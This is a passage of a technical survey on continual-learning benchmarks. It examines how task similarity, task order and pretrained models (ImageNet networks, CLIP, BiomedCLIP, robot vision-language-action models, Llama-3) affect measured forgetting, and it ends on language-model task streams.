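Transfer measures how much training on the first task reduces error on the second before the network trains on the second. Retention measures how much of the improvement on the first task remains after training on the second. A value of 1 means a perfect score, 0 means no better than an untrained network, and a negative value means worse than untrained. The amount forgotten, 1 minus retention, equals the average squared error in the two-feature example if $\rho_a$ is the overlap and the second task's correct answer is randomly 1 or −1, with an average of $\rho_b$.

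| Feature similarity | Readout similarity | Transfer | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the fifth row, the network forgets the first task completely, even though the two tasks have identical inputs and positively correlated answers, and a person would call them similar. When the two tasks have unrelated features, the network retains the first one perfectly, although that sequence would look harder.

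Hiratani checked the predictions with a one-hidden-layer network on a version of MNIST. The target output was each digit's binary code (1001 for 9) multiplied by a random matrix. Shuffling some of the pixels lowered feature similarity, and changing the matrix lowered readout similarity. With unchanged images and an unrelated matrix, transfer and retention both fell below zero. With fully shuffled images and the same matrix, retention stayed high and transfer was about zero. The dip in retention at intermediate feature similarity also appeared, but it vanished after long training, so intermediate similarity isn't worst under every training schedule.

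Hiratani concludes that shuffling pixels is relatively harmless and that researchers need benchmarks beyond it. This complements Farquhar and Gal's explanation of why regularisation methods look good on Permuted MNIST. Split MNIST with a shared two-unit head is close to the harmful case, because the digits in every pair are made of similar pen strokes and the same two output units must stand for a new pair of digits in each task.

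A method can also change the effective similarity between tasks, so which tasks are hard depends partly on the method. If gating leaves a random fraction $\alpha$ of the inputs on for each task, feature similarity in the formulas falls from $\rho_a$ to $\alpha\rho_a$. When two tasks have identical inputs but unrelated answers, leaving half the inputs on raises retention from −1 to 0.69. When the two tasks are identical, the same gating lowers transfer from 1 to 0.75.

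### Splitting a dataset only in part

*Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks* derives similar measures for deep, very wide networks, using the tasks' actual training data. With one shared head, forgetting on the first task after learning a second is approximately

$$F = 2(\gamma_{\text{RF}} - \gamma_{\text{rule}})$$

where $\gamma_{\text{RF}}$ measures how far the two tasks rely on the same features and $\gamma_{\text{rule}}$ how far they use those features in the same way. The paper calls the difference *conflict*. To test the formula, the researchers gave CIFAR-100 images arbitrary labels and controlled how many images two tasks shared and how many labels flipped between them. Conflict predicted forgetting accurately. The overlap between the tasks' images as a whole did not, because it also counts features that neither task needs.

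On Split CIFAR-100 and a split of the handwritten characters in EMNIST, $\gamma_{\text{rule}}$ was close to zero, so most of what the tasks shared caused conflict. Networks trained on permuted streams forgot less, but they forgot more as the proportion of shuffled pixels grew. Hiratani's formula, however, predicts no forgetting for completely unrelated inputs. One likely reason for the difference is that shuffled images still activate some of the same features in a nonlinear network, so their overlap never reaches zero.

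In longer streams, forgetting of the first task built up slowly when the tasks were dissimilar and levelled off quickly when they were similar. Two streams with the same forgetting after the second task can therefore differ greatly in forgetting after the tenth.

The paper finds that a good forgetting score can be misleading in one case with separate heads. The researchers varied the similarity of two MNIST tasks with a split ratio, from identical tasks at 0 to dissimilar tasks at 1. They also very strongly penalized changes to the shared weights. The outcome depended on the load, which is the number of training examples per task divided by the number of hidden units.

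At a split ratio of 0.1, the network learned the second task and forgot part of the first only when the load exceeded 1.54. At a ratio of 0.25, where the tasks are less similar, the load had to exceed 3.03. A network with a load of 2 therefore learns something new and forgets something with the more similar pair. With the less similar pair, it forgets nothing, but it fails on new examples of the second task even though it fits the training examples perfectly. Ranking the pairs by forgetting alone would make the less similar pair look easier. With a weaker penalty, the network handled both tasks reasonably well, even when they were fully split.

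### Difficulty against variety

In *Toward Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning*, Nguyen, Achille and colleagues (2019) asked which properties of a whole stream predict its results. They made a two-class task from every pair of classes in MNIST and in CIFAR-10, which gave 45 tasks per dataset, and drew 120 random streams of five tasks from each dataset. The networks had one head per task.

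Nguyen and colleagues described each task using Task2Vec, which runs a pretrained network on the task's images, trains a new output layer and records how sensitive the result is to each group of weights. These sensitivities form a list of numbers for each task. The distance between a task's list and that of a trivial task estimates its difficulty, and the distance between two tasks' lists estimates how much the tasks differ. They added up the difficulties to get the total complexity of a stream, and the differences between neighbouring tasks to get its heterogeneity. They correlated both measures with the final error of synaptic intelligence and variational continual learning (VCL).

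| Correlation with final error | Synaptic intelligence, CIFAR-10 | VCL, CIFAR-10 | MNIST, range over three methods and three networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total complexity | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.05 to 0.41 |
| Heterogeneity, random streams | 0.30 | 0.21 | −0.01 to 0.18 |
| Heterogeneity, same five tasks in different orders | −0.25 | −0.17 | −0.26 to 0.05 |

Total complexity predicted the error well on CIFAR-10, but this is weak evidence about forgetting. A network makes more errors on harder tasks even if it forgets nothing, and the researchers correlated total complexity with final error, not with the drop from an earlier score.

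The last row is more informative. Random streams with more varied tasks may also contain harder ones, so Nguyen and colleagues kept the same five tasks and changed only their order. Error was then slightly lower when neighbouring tasks differed more, if the difference had any effect. A correlation of −0.25 accounts for about 6% of the variation. These correlations contradict the assumption that variety makes a stream harder, but they're too weak to show that it makes a stream easier.

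One of the CIFAR-10 streams suggests why the similarity of consecutive tasks explains so little of the forgetting. Its tasks, in order, were bird or truck, aeroplane or deer, cat or truck, deer or ship, and car or bird. When VCL learned the third task, its error rose on the second but fell on the first, presumably because the first also involves telling an animal from a truck. A measure that compares only consecutive tasks doesn't capture the similarity between the first and third.

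### From easy to hard and back

Studies disagree about how much task order matters. *A continual learning survey* found little difference between orders, and *Order parameters and phase transitions* leaves order out of its theory because order often has little effect in common streams. But Bell and Lawrence, in *The Effect of Task Ordering in Continual Learning*, found that reordering the same tasks significantly changed forgetting. *Learning to Learn* (2022) reports that order affected results on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 with ordinary training, elastic weight consolidation and Learning without Forgetting.

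Li and Hiratani (2025), in *Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks*, propose a reason based on similarity. From a linear model like Hiratani's, they derive two rules for task order. Tasks should go from least to most typical, and neighbouring tasks should be dissimilar. The second rule agrees with the negative correlations that Nguyen and colleagues found.

Benchmarks can also order whole datasets by difficulty. M2I goes through MNIST, Omniglot, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, and I2M uses the reverse order. Both use ten classes from each dataset and 500 images per class, with every image resized to 64 by 64 pixels. A network trained on one dataset alone reached an accuracy between 64% (Tiny ImageNet) and 98% (MNIST). The table gives the average accuracy of a small convolutional network for each order.

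| Average accuracy (%) | Class-incremental, easy first | Class-incremental, hard first | Task-incremental, easy first | Task-incremental, hard first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 21.3 | 19.9 | 41.1 | 33.4 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 22.0 | 19.0 | 39.5 | 34.0 |
| Replay, 200 images | 75.5 | 55.0 | 73.0 | 57.1 |
| Retraining on all data so far | 86.8 | 73.5 | 81.9 | 66.3 |
| Separate networks | – | – | 87.2 | 69.5 |

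The much higher scores with the easy datasets first may not reflect a real benefit of that order. Separate networks (last row) also score 18 points higher that way, even though they never affect one another and so order can't help or hurt them. The difference comes from the average, which includes every test on every dataset seen so far, so the first dataset counts six times and the last only once. Applying the same average to the single-dataset accuracies gives 88% with the easy datasets first and 76% with the hard ones first, while a plain average over the six datasets is 82% either way. The benchmark's designers acknowledge that their metric favours the easy-first order.

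Dividing by a reference from the same direction removes most of this effect. Order made almost no difference in the task-incremental condition, where replay reached 84% of the separate networks' score with the easy datasets first and 82% with the hard ones first. The corresponding figures were 77% and 79% for one larger network, and 78% and 80% for another. In the class-incremental condition, replay reached 87% of the score of retraining on all data with the easy datasets first, but only 75% with the hard ones first, and the larger networks had gaps of 10 and 12 points. Part of the order effect therefore remains when the network has to choose among all classes.

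Average accuracy was higher with the easy datasets first, but forgetting was worse. Under ordinary training in the task-incremental condition, backward transfer was −23 points with the easy datasets first and −16 with the hard ones first. The position of the easy datasets in the stream partly explains both differences. A network has more points to lose on MNIST than on Tiny ImageNet, so forgetting tends to be larger when MNIST comes early.

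### Reading a forgetting score without a similarity measure

A forgetting score near zero has at least three possible causes. The tasks may have used separate features, they may have been so similar that training on the second continued training on the first, or the method may have stopped the network from learning the second. The second task's score just after training on it can show whether the last cause applies, but telling the other two apart requires some measure of task similarity.

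On a split benchmark, the tasks usually share many features because the images come from one source. With a shared head, the network has to map those features to new answers, so the theory predicts heavy forgetting. The same network may not forget as much on unrelated tasks. On an aggregated benchmark, heavy forgetting may come from conflict between datasets that the network represents similarly, or from differences in the datasets' size and difficulty. Light forgetting may only mean that the datasets hardly interact. Knowing that a stream is diverse is therefore not enough to tell whether it is a harder test.

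Researchers could measure similarity directly. The conflict measure needs only each task's training data and the network's features, and Task2Vec needs a pretrained network. CTrL instead builds known relations between tasks into its streams. Ramasesh and colleagues' experiments with animals and objects suggest measuring similarity on the network being tested, after it has learned the earlier tasks, because the same two tasks can be similar for one network and different for another.

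## What do these benchmarks show when the model is already pretrained?

Most networks in the experiments so far started from random weights, so they learned almost entirely from the stream. Engineers who need an image classifier today usually start from a pretrained model, which has already learned general features from a million or more images. In *Continually Learning Representations at Scale*, Galashov, Mitrovic and colleagues (2023) tested what the usual split benchmarks still measure with a pretrained model.

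### Frozen features on split datasets

In one study, researchers froze a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, that had been pretrained on ImageNet, and trained only a linear output head for each task. The network can't forget under this linear evaluation, because training on one task changes nothing that another task uses. They compared a network pretrained with the ImageNet labels to three pretrained with methods (BYOL, ReLICv2 and SemPPL) that learn mostly by comparing altered copies of images.

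| Accuracy with task identity (%) | Split CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | Split CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | Split Tiny ImageNet, 10 tasks | Split ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear heads, no pretraining | 31.3 | 42.3 | 25.4 | 9.1 |
| Best published method | 63.3 | 73.7 | 48.2 | 66.1 |
| Joint training on all tasks | 68.8 | 79.6 | 61.4 | – |
| Frozen, pretrained with labels | 69.3 | 78.1 | 74.7 | 85.8 |
| Frozen, BYOL | 73.5 | 82.0 | 76.8 | 76.2 |
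| Frozen, ReLICv2 | 79.5 | 86.2 | 81.9 | 75.6 |
| Frozen, SemPPL | 79.0 | 86.6 | 82.4 | 78.9 |

On Split CIFAR-100 with ten tasks, the best frozen network reached 79.48%, 16 points above the best published continual-learning method. It also beat joint training, which researchers normally treat as the upper limit for the benchmark.

The comparison is unequal because the pretrained network used over a million ImageNet photographs as well as CIFAR-100, so it is poor evidence about the quality of the published methods. But anyone can download a network pretrained on ImageNet and use it to get a top score on the benchmark without doing any continual learning.

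### What fine-tuning adds

Galashov and colleagues then let the features train too, starting from the ReLICv2 network. The table gives the results for ten tasks.

| | Final average accuracy (%) | Accuracy just after each task (%) | Forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen features | 79.48 | 79.48 | 0 |
| All layers at the same learning rate | 75.57 | 87.93 | 13.73 |
| Same rate, with the ReLICv2 loss added | 81.78 | 87.44 | 6.29 |
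| Features at a tenth of the heads' rate | 83.31 | 85.97 | 2.96 |

(The paper's formula for forgetting divides by all ten tasks, but its numbers match a division by the nine tasks that have later ones.)

With a single learning rate for all its layers, the network learned each task over eight points better than the frozen one, but then lost more than it had gained. Using a learning rate ten times lower for the features kept most of the gain and avoided most of the loss. The best fine-tuned network finished four points above the frozen one. With 20 tasks, the lead was less than one point, 87.00% against 86.16%.

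These results explain why a benchmark can't show whether a method learns features continually if frozen features nearly solve it. A good method would keep improving its features as data arrive, without making them worse for earlier tasks. But on ten-task Split CIFAR-100, a network that never changes its features scores higher than one that improves them for each new task and forgets some of the improvement. A new method that ends at 80% with low forgetting may have learned new features and protected them well, or it may have barely changed its features.

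The output head can still forget even when the pretrained features are frozen. When the researchers withheld task identity, the frozen ReLICv2 features fed a single head for all 100 classes, and plain training on the stream ended at 46.88% accuracy, with 24 points of forgetting. Training on the newest classes pushed down the scores of the old ones, just as on Split MNIST. Adding a small batch with two stored examples per earlier task at every step raised accuracy to 69.56% and cut forgetting to about four points. So with frozen features, the class-incremental version tests only how well a method trains a linear classifier.

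### Class averages as a baseline

An even simpler classifier avoids that problem. Janson, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Baseline that Questions the Use of Pretrained-Models in Continual Learning*, passed every training image through a frozen vision transformer, pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k collection, and stored each class's average features. A test image gets the label of the nearest average. The method trains no weights and needs no task identity or stored images. Pelosin (2022), in *Simpler is Better*, had proposed much the same baseline a few months earlier, using only a few kilobytes of memory.

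Janson and colleagues compared their baseline with other methods that started from the same pretrained transformer. The best of these was Learning to Prompt, which trains extra inputs for the frozen transformer.

| Final average accuracy (%) | Split CIFAR-100 | 5-Datasets | Split ImageNet-R | CORe50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 33.6 | 20.1 | 28.9 | – |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 47.0 | 50.9 | 35.0 | 74.8 |
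| Learning to Prompt | 83.8 | 81.1 | 61.6 | 78.3 |
| Class averages | 83.7 | 79.8 | 55.6 | 83.2 |
| Best method with stored images | 86.3 | 89.0 | 66.7 | 81.1 |
| Joint training | 90.9 | 93.9 | 79.1 | – |

On Split CIFAR-100, classifying by class averages reached 83.70% accuracy, Learning to Prompt reached 83.83%, and plain replay with 50 stored images per class reached 82.53%. Pretraining did not fix the older approaches, since fine-tuning the whole transformer without protection against forgetting ended at 33.6%.

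Janson and colleagues also trained an ordinary linear layer on top of the frozen transformer, using the Split CIFAR-100 stream. It scored 17.72%, 66 points below the classifier based on class averages. Both used the same features, so the gap comes from the classifier.

Pretraining also changes how methods rank. Lee, Zhong and Wang (2022), in *Do Pre-trained Models Benefit Equally in Continual Learning?*, found that it helps some methods far more than others, so a weak method can become one of the best once all of them start from a pretrained model. Rankings from networks trained from scratch on a split dataset are therefore unreliable for someone who will start from a pretrained model.

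### Do more varied datasets leave more to learn?

The table above suggests that variety isn't the deciding factor. Class averages reached 92% of the joint-training score on Split CIFAR-100, 85% on 5-Datasets and only 70% on Split ImageNet-R. Split ImageNet-R divides a single dataset, which shows 200 kinds of objects in unusual styles, such as cartoons, graffiti and origami.

Prabhu and colleagues found something similar when they replaced RanDumb's random features with those of a frozen transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k. They kept RanDumb's classifier, which uses class averages. The first task had two classes, and each later task added one.

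| Final accuracy (%) | Birds | VTAB | CIFAR-100 | OmniBenchmark | Cars | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLCA | 82.1 | – | 86.8 | – | 18.2 | 54.2 | – |
| RanPAC | 89.6 | 91.9 | 89.4 | 75.3 | 57.3 | 69.4 | 33.8 |
| RanDumb | 88.5 | 92.4 | 86.8 | 75.3 | 67.1 | 64.9 | 42.2 |
| Joint training | 91.1 | 95.5 | 93.8 | 83.8 | 86.9 | 86.6 | 70.8 |
| RanDumb as a share of joint training | 97% | 97% | 93% | 92% | 77% | 75% | 60% |

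SLCA keeps training the transformer throughout the stream, and it never beat the frozen version. RanPAC, which adapts the features on the first task only and then freezes them, was ahead on three datasets, behind on three and level on one. Most methods that train prompts collapsed in this test. Prabhu and colleagues suspect that a prompt trained to separate just two classes learns little that helps with later classes.

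VTAB, the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark, draws on many different datasets, but its stream left almost no room above the frozen features. The most room remained on ImageNet-A, a single collection of difficult photographs. (The paper calls the bottom row the share of the gap that RanDumb covers, but it is one accuracy divided by the other.)

Galashov and colleagues also turned to VTAB for tasks further from ImageNet. They took four of its tasks and gave each 1,000 labelled images, 200 of them for choosing settings. In Oxford-IIIT Pets, the model names the breed of a cat or dog. In DM-Lab, it judges distances in scenes from a game-like 3D environment. The other two tasks use dSprites, a set of generated pictures of simple shapes. The model identifies a shape's orientation in one and its position in the other.

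On each task they compared training from scratch, a linear head on frozen features, and two ways of fine-tuning the whole network. Pretraining usually helped, but training from scratch did best on the position task. A likely reason is that pretraining on ImageNet teaches a network to recognise a dog anywhere in the picture, so the features keep less information about location.

A task like this could make a benchmark informative again, because a learner has to change its features to do well. But the experiment involved no continual learning, since the network learned each of the four tasks separately. It doesn't show whether a method could adapt to the position task and still recognise pets afterwards.

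### A sequence for models that match images with text

OpenAI's CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions to give matching pairs similar features. To classify a photograph, a user turns each class name into a sentence such as "a photo of a beagle" and picks the sentence whose features are closest to the photograph's. CLIP therefore needs no output head and can attempt a task before training on any of its examples, which is called zero-shot classification.

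Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing Zero-Shot Transfer Degradation in Continual Learning of Vision-Language Models*, point out that fine-tuning a pretrained model on a new task can damage what it learned on earlier tasks, as in an ordinary network. It can also damage the model's zero-shot ability, meaning its ability on tasks it has never trained on. Replaying stored images of earlier tasks protects those tasks but somewhat weakens the zero-shot ability, and nobody outside OpenAI can replay the pretraining data.

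Zheng and colleagues built Multi-domain Task Incremental Learning (MTIL) to measure both losses. The model learns 11 existing datasets in sequence, with subjects ranging from animal species to aircraft models, and receives the task identity at test time. They combined different datasets because most earlier benchmarks split one dataset, so all the classes belonged to a single domain.

MTIL uses the matrix of accuracies $R_{i,j}$ (task $j$ after training on task $i$), and its first score, Transfer, averages the entries above the diagonal:

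$$\text{Transfer} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=2}^{T}\left(\frac{1}{j-1}\sum_{i=1}^{j-1} R_{i,j}\right)$$

If the model scores 60% on the third task after training on the first and 52% after training on the second, the third task contributes the mean, 56%. An ordinary network on Split CIFAR-100 can only guess at tasks it hasn't been trained on, but CLIP can use the class names to classify images, so its scores on those tasks measure ability. The other two scores are Avg., the mean accuracy over all datasets and all test times, and Last, the average accuracy at the end of training.

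Transfer is an absolute score and doesn't measure change, so it has to be compared with the score of the untouched model. A model that never trained would keep all its zero-shot ability, and only the other two scores would show that it had learned nothing.

With plain fine-tuning, Zheng and colleagues measured a Transfer of 44.6% and a Last of 77.3%. Their method, ZSCL, also shows the model 100,000 ImageNet images at each step of the stream and penalises it for matching them to a set of sentences differently from the original CLIP. This penalty raised Transfer to 56.8% and Last to 83.0%. Random sentences gave 58.7% and 83.8%, so the sentences hardly needed to be meaningful.

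### Results from 2025 and 2026

MTIL is now a standard test for continual learning with CLIP, though not all papers use the same version. *Memory-Free Continual Learning with Null Space Adaptation for Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models* (2025) keeps the 11 tasks and adds Split CIFAR-100 in 10, 20 and 50 tasks to test longer streams, which MTIL's 11 datasets can't provide.

*TASSO* (Sun, Barbato and colleagues, 2026) uses eight datasets: aircraft, textures, satellite images, flowers, food, pets, cars and human actions. It starts the sequence at each dataset in turn, which gives eight orders, so that the result doesn't depend on one lucky order. It measures forgetting as the largest drop in performance on each task after the model has learned it, averaged over tasks. It measures zero-shot loss as the largest drop on tasks still to come, compared with the original CLIP.

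| Mean over eight orders | Final accuracy (%) | Forgetting (points) | Zero-shot loss (points) | Final accuracy without task identity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 75.2 | 12.0 | 21.2 | 73.9 |
| Learning without forgetting | 78.8 | 8.6 | 10.0 | 76.4 |
| ZSCL | 82.9 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 81.5 |
| GIFT (2025) | 83.5 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 82.0 |
| SnD | 84.9 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 83.8 |
| TASSO | 85.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 85.2 |

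GIFT replaces ZSCL's reference images with generated ones. SnD compares the model with both the original CLIP and the model from the previous task, while TASSO compares it only with the previous model. TASSO also trains on each new task partly within a small subspace of the features, which makes it easier to keep the rest unchanged.

Plain fine-tuning lowered accuracy more on tasks the model hadn't been trained on yet than on tasks it had already learned, so a benchmark that scored only the learned tasks would have missed most of the loss. The best methods have nearly eliminated both losses, and the most recent gain in accuracy is about one point.

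Even plain fine-tuning lost only about one point when task identity was withheld and the model had to choose among all 694 class names. On Split MNIST, withholding task identity cut the accuracy of ordinary training from over 90% to about 20%. The variety of the datasets probably explains part of the difference, because a satellite image is hard to mistake for a plate of food. The classifier also matters, because Sun and colleagues keep the text encoder frozen and there is no newly trained output unit to favour the latest classes.

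Order still mattered for plain fine-tuning, which ended at 78.0% when the satellite images came first and at 68.7% when they came last. TASSO stayed between 85.7% and 86.1% in all eight orders.

MTIL rests on the assumption that the pretrained model's ability is worth preserving. *Forging a Dynamic Memory* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) built a medical counterpart on BiomedCLIP, a CLIP-type model trained on figures and captions from scientific articles. One of the paper's streams has nine datasets of X-rays, tissue slides and retinal photographs. BiomedCLIP averaged 53.0% on them without further training. Fine-tuning a separate model on each dataset raised the average to 85.2%, and PRIMED, the method the paper proposes, averaged 82.1% after training on the whole stream.

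Chen and colleagues' other stream has six harder datasets, including skin lesions in 33 classes and bone-marrow cells in 21. BiomedCLIP started at 9.9%, and they dropped the Transfer score because it had too little zero-shot ability to measure. ZSCL, which holds the model close to its starting point, ended at 53.7% and 48.3% in two task orders. Plain fine-tuning did better, with 61.0% and 60.0%. GIFT, which compares the model with an earlier version of itself, got about 66% in both orders, so that kind of comparison doesn't always hurt. But a method's rank on the original MTIL depends partly on how well CLIP could already classify those datasets.

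### Benchmark data in the pretraining set

A pretrained model may do well on a dataset because it was trained on the same data. MTIL's datasets are public, and photographs of flowers, pets and cars are common online, so CLIP's 400 million training pairs could include the test images or close matches. The zero-shot score would then partly measure memorization, and a method that "preserves zero-shot ability" would partly be preserving what was memorized. CLIP's training data are private, so outside researchers can't search them directly for the test images.

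Indirect evidence comes from a case of known overlap, the linear evaluation by Galashov and colleagues. Their networks had pretrained on ImageNet, and Split ImageNet consists of the same classes. The network pretrained with labels had therefore already learned to distinguish the classes that the stream presented as new. It scored 85.8%, about 7 to 10 points above the other three. On Split CIFAR-100 with ten tasks, it was the worst of the four, ten points behind the best. Galashov and colleagues attribute its lead on Split ImageNet to how close that benchmark is to the pretraining data, so overlap can change which pretrained model looks best.

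The effect varies by dataset. Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes also come from ImageNet, but the network pretrained with labels did worst of the four networks on it. Tiny ImageNet's images are much smaller, which may have cancelled the advantage.

A model trained on web data may also do poorly on a public dataset. Zheng and colleagues report that CLIP scores below 60% on MNIST, one of the best-known datasets in the field, and attribute this to a shortage of relevant captioned images in its training data.

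Chen and colleagues chose BiomedCLIP and their benchmark datasets partly to prevent overlap between the model's pretraining data and the benchmark. BiomedCLIP's score of 9.9% on the harder stream is what one would expect if they succeeded, but a model could also score that low on familiar images if the classes were hard enough.

### Moving the stream into pretraining

Galashov and colleagues propose controlling the pretraining data completely. They want the stream to consist of large pretraining datasets, with smaller tasks used only to test the features the model learns. After each stage, the experimenter fine-tunes a separate copy of the model for each test task and discards it afterward, so the tests don't affect training on the stream.

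For a first version, they cut ImageNet in two. In one variant, the network pretrains on 100 classes and then meets the other 900. In the other, it pretrains on 398 classes of animals and then meets 602 classes of man-made and other things. They compared three ways of handling the new data:

- continual fine-tuning, which continues from the old network on the new classes only
- warm-starting, which continues from the old network on old and new classes together
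- training a new network from scratch on everything

Continual fine-tuning always scored lowest on the full ImageNet test because the network forgot the first classes. Warm-starting beat training from scratch, but its advantage shrank as the computing budget grew.

On the VTAB tasks, again with 1,000 images each, the strategies differed mainly on natural photographs. After the move from animals to artifacts, continual fine-tuning quickly improved on SUN397, a dataset of scenes, but got worse on Oxford-IIIT Pets. Warm-starting improved slightly less on SUN397 and did not get worse on Pets. The strategies hardly differed on VTAB's specialised and structured tasks, which resemble ImageNet less.

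This design combines the two kinds of benchmark. It trains the network on a split dataset, so the experimenter knows exactly what the network saw and when, then tests it on a varied collection of datasets, which can reveal what kind of feature got lost. It takes a lot of compute, since some runs made 1,000 passes over the first part of ImageNet before continual training began. It also has only one switch between datasets, so it can't show how losses add up over a long stream.

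### Pretrained robot models on LIBERO

LIBERO is a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm learns household tasks from demonstrations. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) used four of its suites, each with ten tasks in a fixed order. In one suite, the arm always moves a black bowl to a plate, but the bowl starts in a different place in each task. In another, the arm puts a different grocery item in a basket in each task. The LIBERO-10 suite has the most varied scenes and goals.

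The study compared two pretrained models, Pi0 and GR00T N1.5, with policies of 15 to 26 million weights that learned mostly from scratch. The pretrained models had three billion weights each and had already learned from images, text and robot demonstrations. All of the models and policies used replay. The study measured forgetting as the average drop in a task's success rate across all later tests, where 0 means no loss and 1 means a drop from certain success to certain failure.

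With 1,000 stored moments per task, about a fifth of the data, average forgetting over the four suites was −0.02 for Pi0 and 0.03 for GR00T, compared with 0.25 for a small transformer. The next table shows results with less replay and leaves out LIBERO-10.

| Average forgetting, three suites | 1,000 stored per task | 100 stored | 10 stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pi0 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.75 |
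| Small transformer | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Small diffusion policy | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.78 |

Without replay, pretraining gave no such protection. On the grocery suite, forgetting was 0.70 for Pi0 and 0.75 for GR00T, and elastic weight consolidation barely changed it (0.61 and 0.77). Only the part of GR00T that produces movements trains during the stream, while its vision and language parts stay frozen, so this is the same pattern as a linear head forgetting on top of frozen image features. The claim in the study's title holds only when the robot can also practise some of its old tasks.

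The evidence that pretraining causes the resistance is also mixed. With 1,000 stored moments, a model with Pi0's architecture trained from random weights hardly forgot either, though its average success rate was 0.66, against 0.86 for the fully pretrained model. Among models trained from scratch, forgetting fell from 0.11 to below zero as model size increased, so size seems to account for part of the effect. Pretraining mattered more for learning tasks well, and for remembering them when few moments were stored.

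The starting level also matters when comparing forgetting on LIBERO-10. With 100 stored moments per task, the pretrained GR00T had higher forgetting than the small transformer (0.53 against 0.38) but lost a smaller share of what it had learned. GR00T lost about three fifths of its initial 85% success rate, and the small transformer lost nearly all of its initial 40%.

Pi0 quickly regained much of what it seemed to forget. After it had learned one further task, the researchers took its vision and language parts and retrained the model on the old task with all of that task's data. It reached its earlier best performance in 6% to 11% of the original training steps. The small transformer needed a third of the original steps on one suite and more than the original number on the other three. Inamdar and colleagues' networks also recovered after brief practice, though they had trained from scratch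 on simple images.

The study doesn't check whether the robot demonstrations used for pretraining resemble LIBERO's. However, a version of Pi0 that started from a pretrained vision-language model, with no pretraining on robot data, averaged a success rate of 0.90 and forgot almost nothing with 1,000 stored moments. Good results with a large memory therefore don't require earlier practice on similar robot tasks. With only ten stored moments, the version that had also pretrained on robot data forgot less than the other two, and similarity between its pretraining data and the benchmark could have helped.

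## How are language models and agents tested?

Most text benchmarks use the aggregated design, because hundreds of public language datasets exist and a language model can read all of them as plain text. An early example is decaNLP, the Natural Language Decathlon (McCann, Keskar and colleagues, 2018), which borrowed the Visual Decathlon's idea of ten varied tasks for one model. The tasks are answering questions about a passage, translating English to German, summarising news, judging whether one sentence follows from another, classifying sentiment, identifying who did what to whom, extracting facts, tracking a customer's wishes in a restaurant-booking dialogue, turning questions into database queries, and deciding what a pronoun refers to.

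McCann and colleagues rewrote every example as a question, a context and an answer. In the translation task, the context is an English sentence and the question is a request to translate it into German. With this format the model doesn't need a separate output head for each dataset, but it can always identify the task from the question. The total score is the sum of ten scores between 0 and 100, without the Visual Decathlon's comparison to a baseline. In the main experiments the model trained on all ten tasks together, so the first decaNLP results didn't measure forgetting.

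Sun, Ho and Lee (2019) tested their method, LAMOL, on five of the ten tasks in sequence. Before each new task, a small language model generates imitation examples of the earlier tasks, then trains on them along with the new data. LAMOL scored only two to three percent lower than a model trained on all five tasks at once.

### What current papers train on

Papers from 2026 mostly use other streams. One is TRACE, from 2023. Two others have 15 tasks each: Long Sequence, which consists of classification tasks, and a stream drawn from Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of more than 1,600 text tasks with written instructions. *Task-Differentiated Atomic Skill Expansion and Routing for Continual Learning* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) introduced the newest of the four, HeteroCLBench, in June 2026.

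| Stream | Tasks | Contents | Training examples per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE | 8 | Chinese stance detection, central-bank statements, meeting summaries, code completion, science questions, two sets of arithmetic problems, simplifying German news | 5,000 |
| Long Sequence | 15 | Four sentiment datasets, three of topics, three of inference, three of question answering, one of paraphrases, one of word senses | 1,000 |
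| Super-NaturalInstructions | 15 | Three tasks each of dialogue, information extraction, question answering, summarising and sentiment | 1,000 |
| HeteroCLBench | 19 | Among others, mathematics, describing code, translating Persian into Hebrew, spotting toxic comments, judging everyday ethics, emotions in tweets | up to 4,000 |

Wang and colleagues chose the HeteroCLBench tasks to be as different from one another as possible. They listed nine broad abilities, chose 19 tasks to cover them, most of which came from Super-NaturalInstructions, and put the tasks in a random order. They did not measure similarity, so "dissimilar" here means that the tasks look different to a person.

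The table shows their results with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model with eight billion weights. Tasks with a fixed answer are scored by exact match, and the others by ROUGE-L.

| HeteroCLBench | Final average score | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 50.8 | −13.5 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 53.6 | −13.1 |
| LAMOL | 53.7 | −14.5 |
| CL-MoE | 54.7 | −15.1 |
| MoE-LoRA | 55.2 | −11.5 |
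| I-LoRA | 61.8 | −1.6 |
| Replay | 62.7 | −2.0 |
| TASER | 63.3 | −0.9 |
| All tasks together | 65.7 | – |

TASER, the paper's own method, adds a small set of LoRA weights for each task, sized by how much of the new task the existing sets can't cover. It also trains a router to choose which sets to use for each input. It beats plain replay by 0.6 points, but the table doesn't show the spread over repeated runs. LAMOL, which had nearly matched joint training on five decaNLP tasks, scores three points higher than plain fine-tuning here. Wang and colleagues gave it 200 imitation examples per earlier task, and more might have helped.

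Plain fine-tuning ends far behind joint training on some tasks but not on others. It scores 56 against 87 on identifying emotions in tweets and 47 against 93 on finding names in text. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing a plausible next sentence, it is slightly ahead (81 against 80).

### Do methods rank differently on dissimilar tasks?

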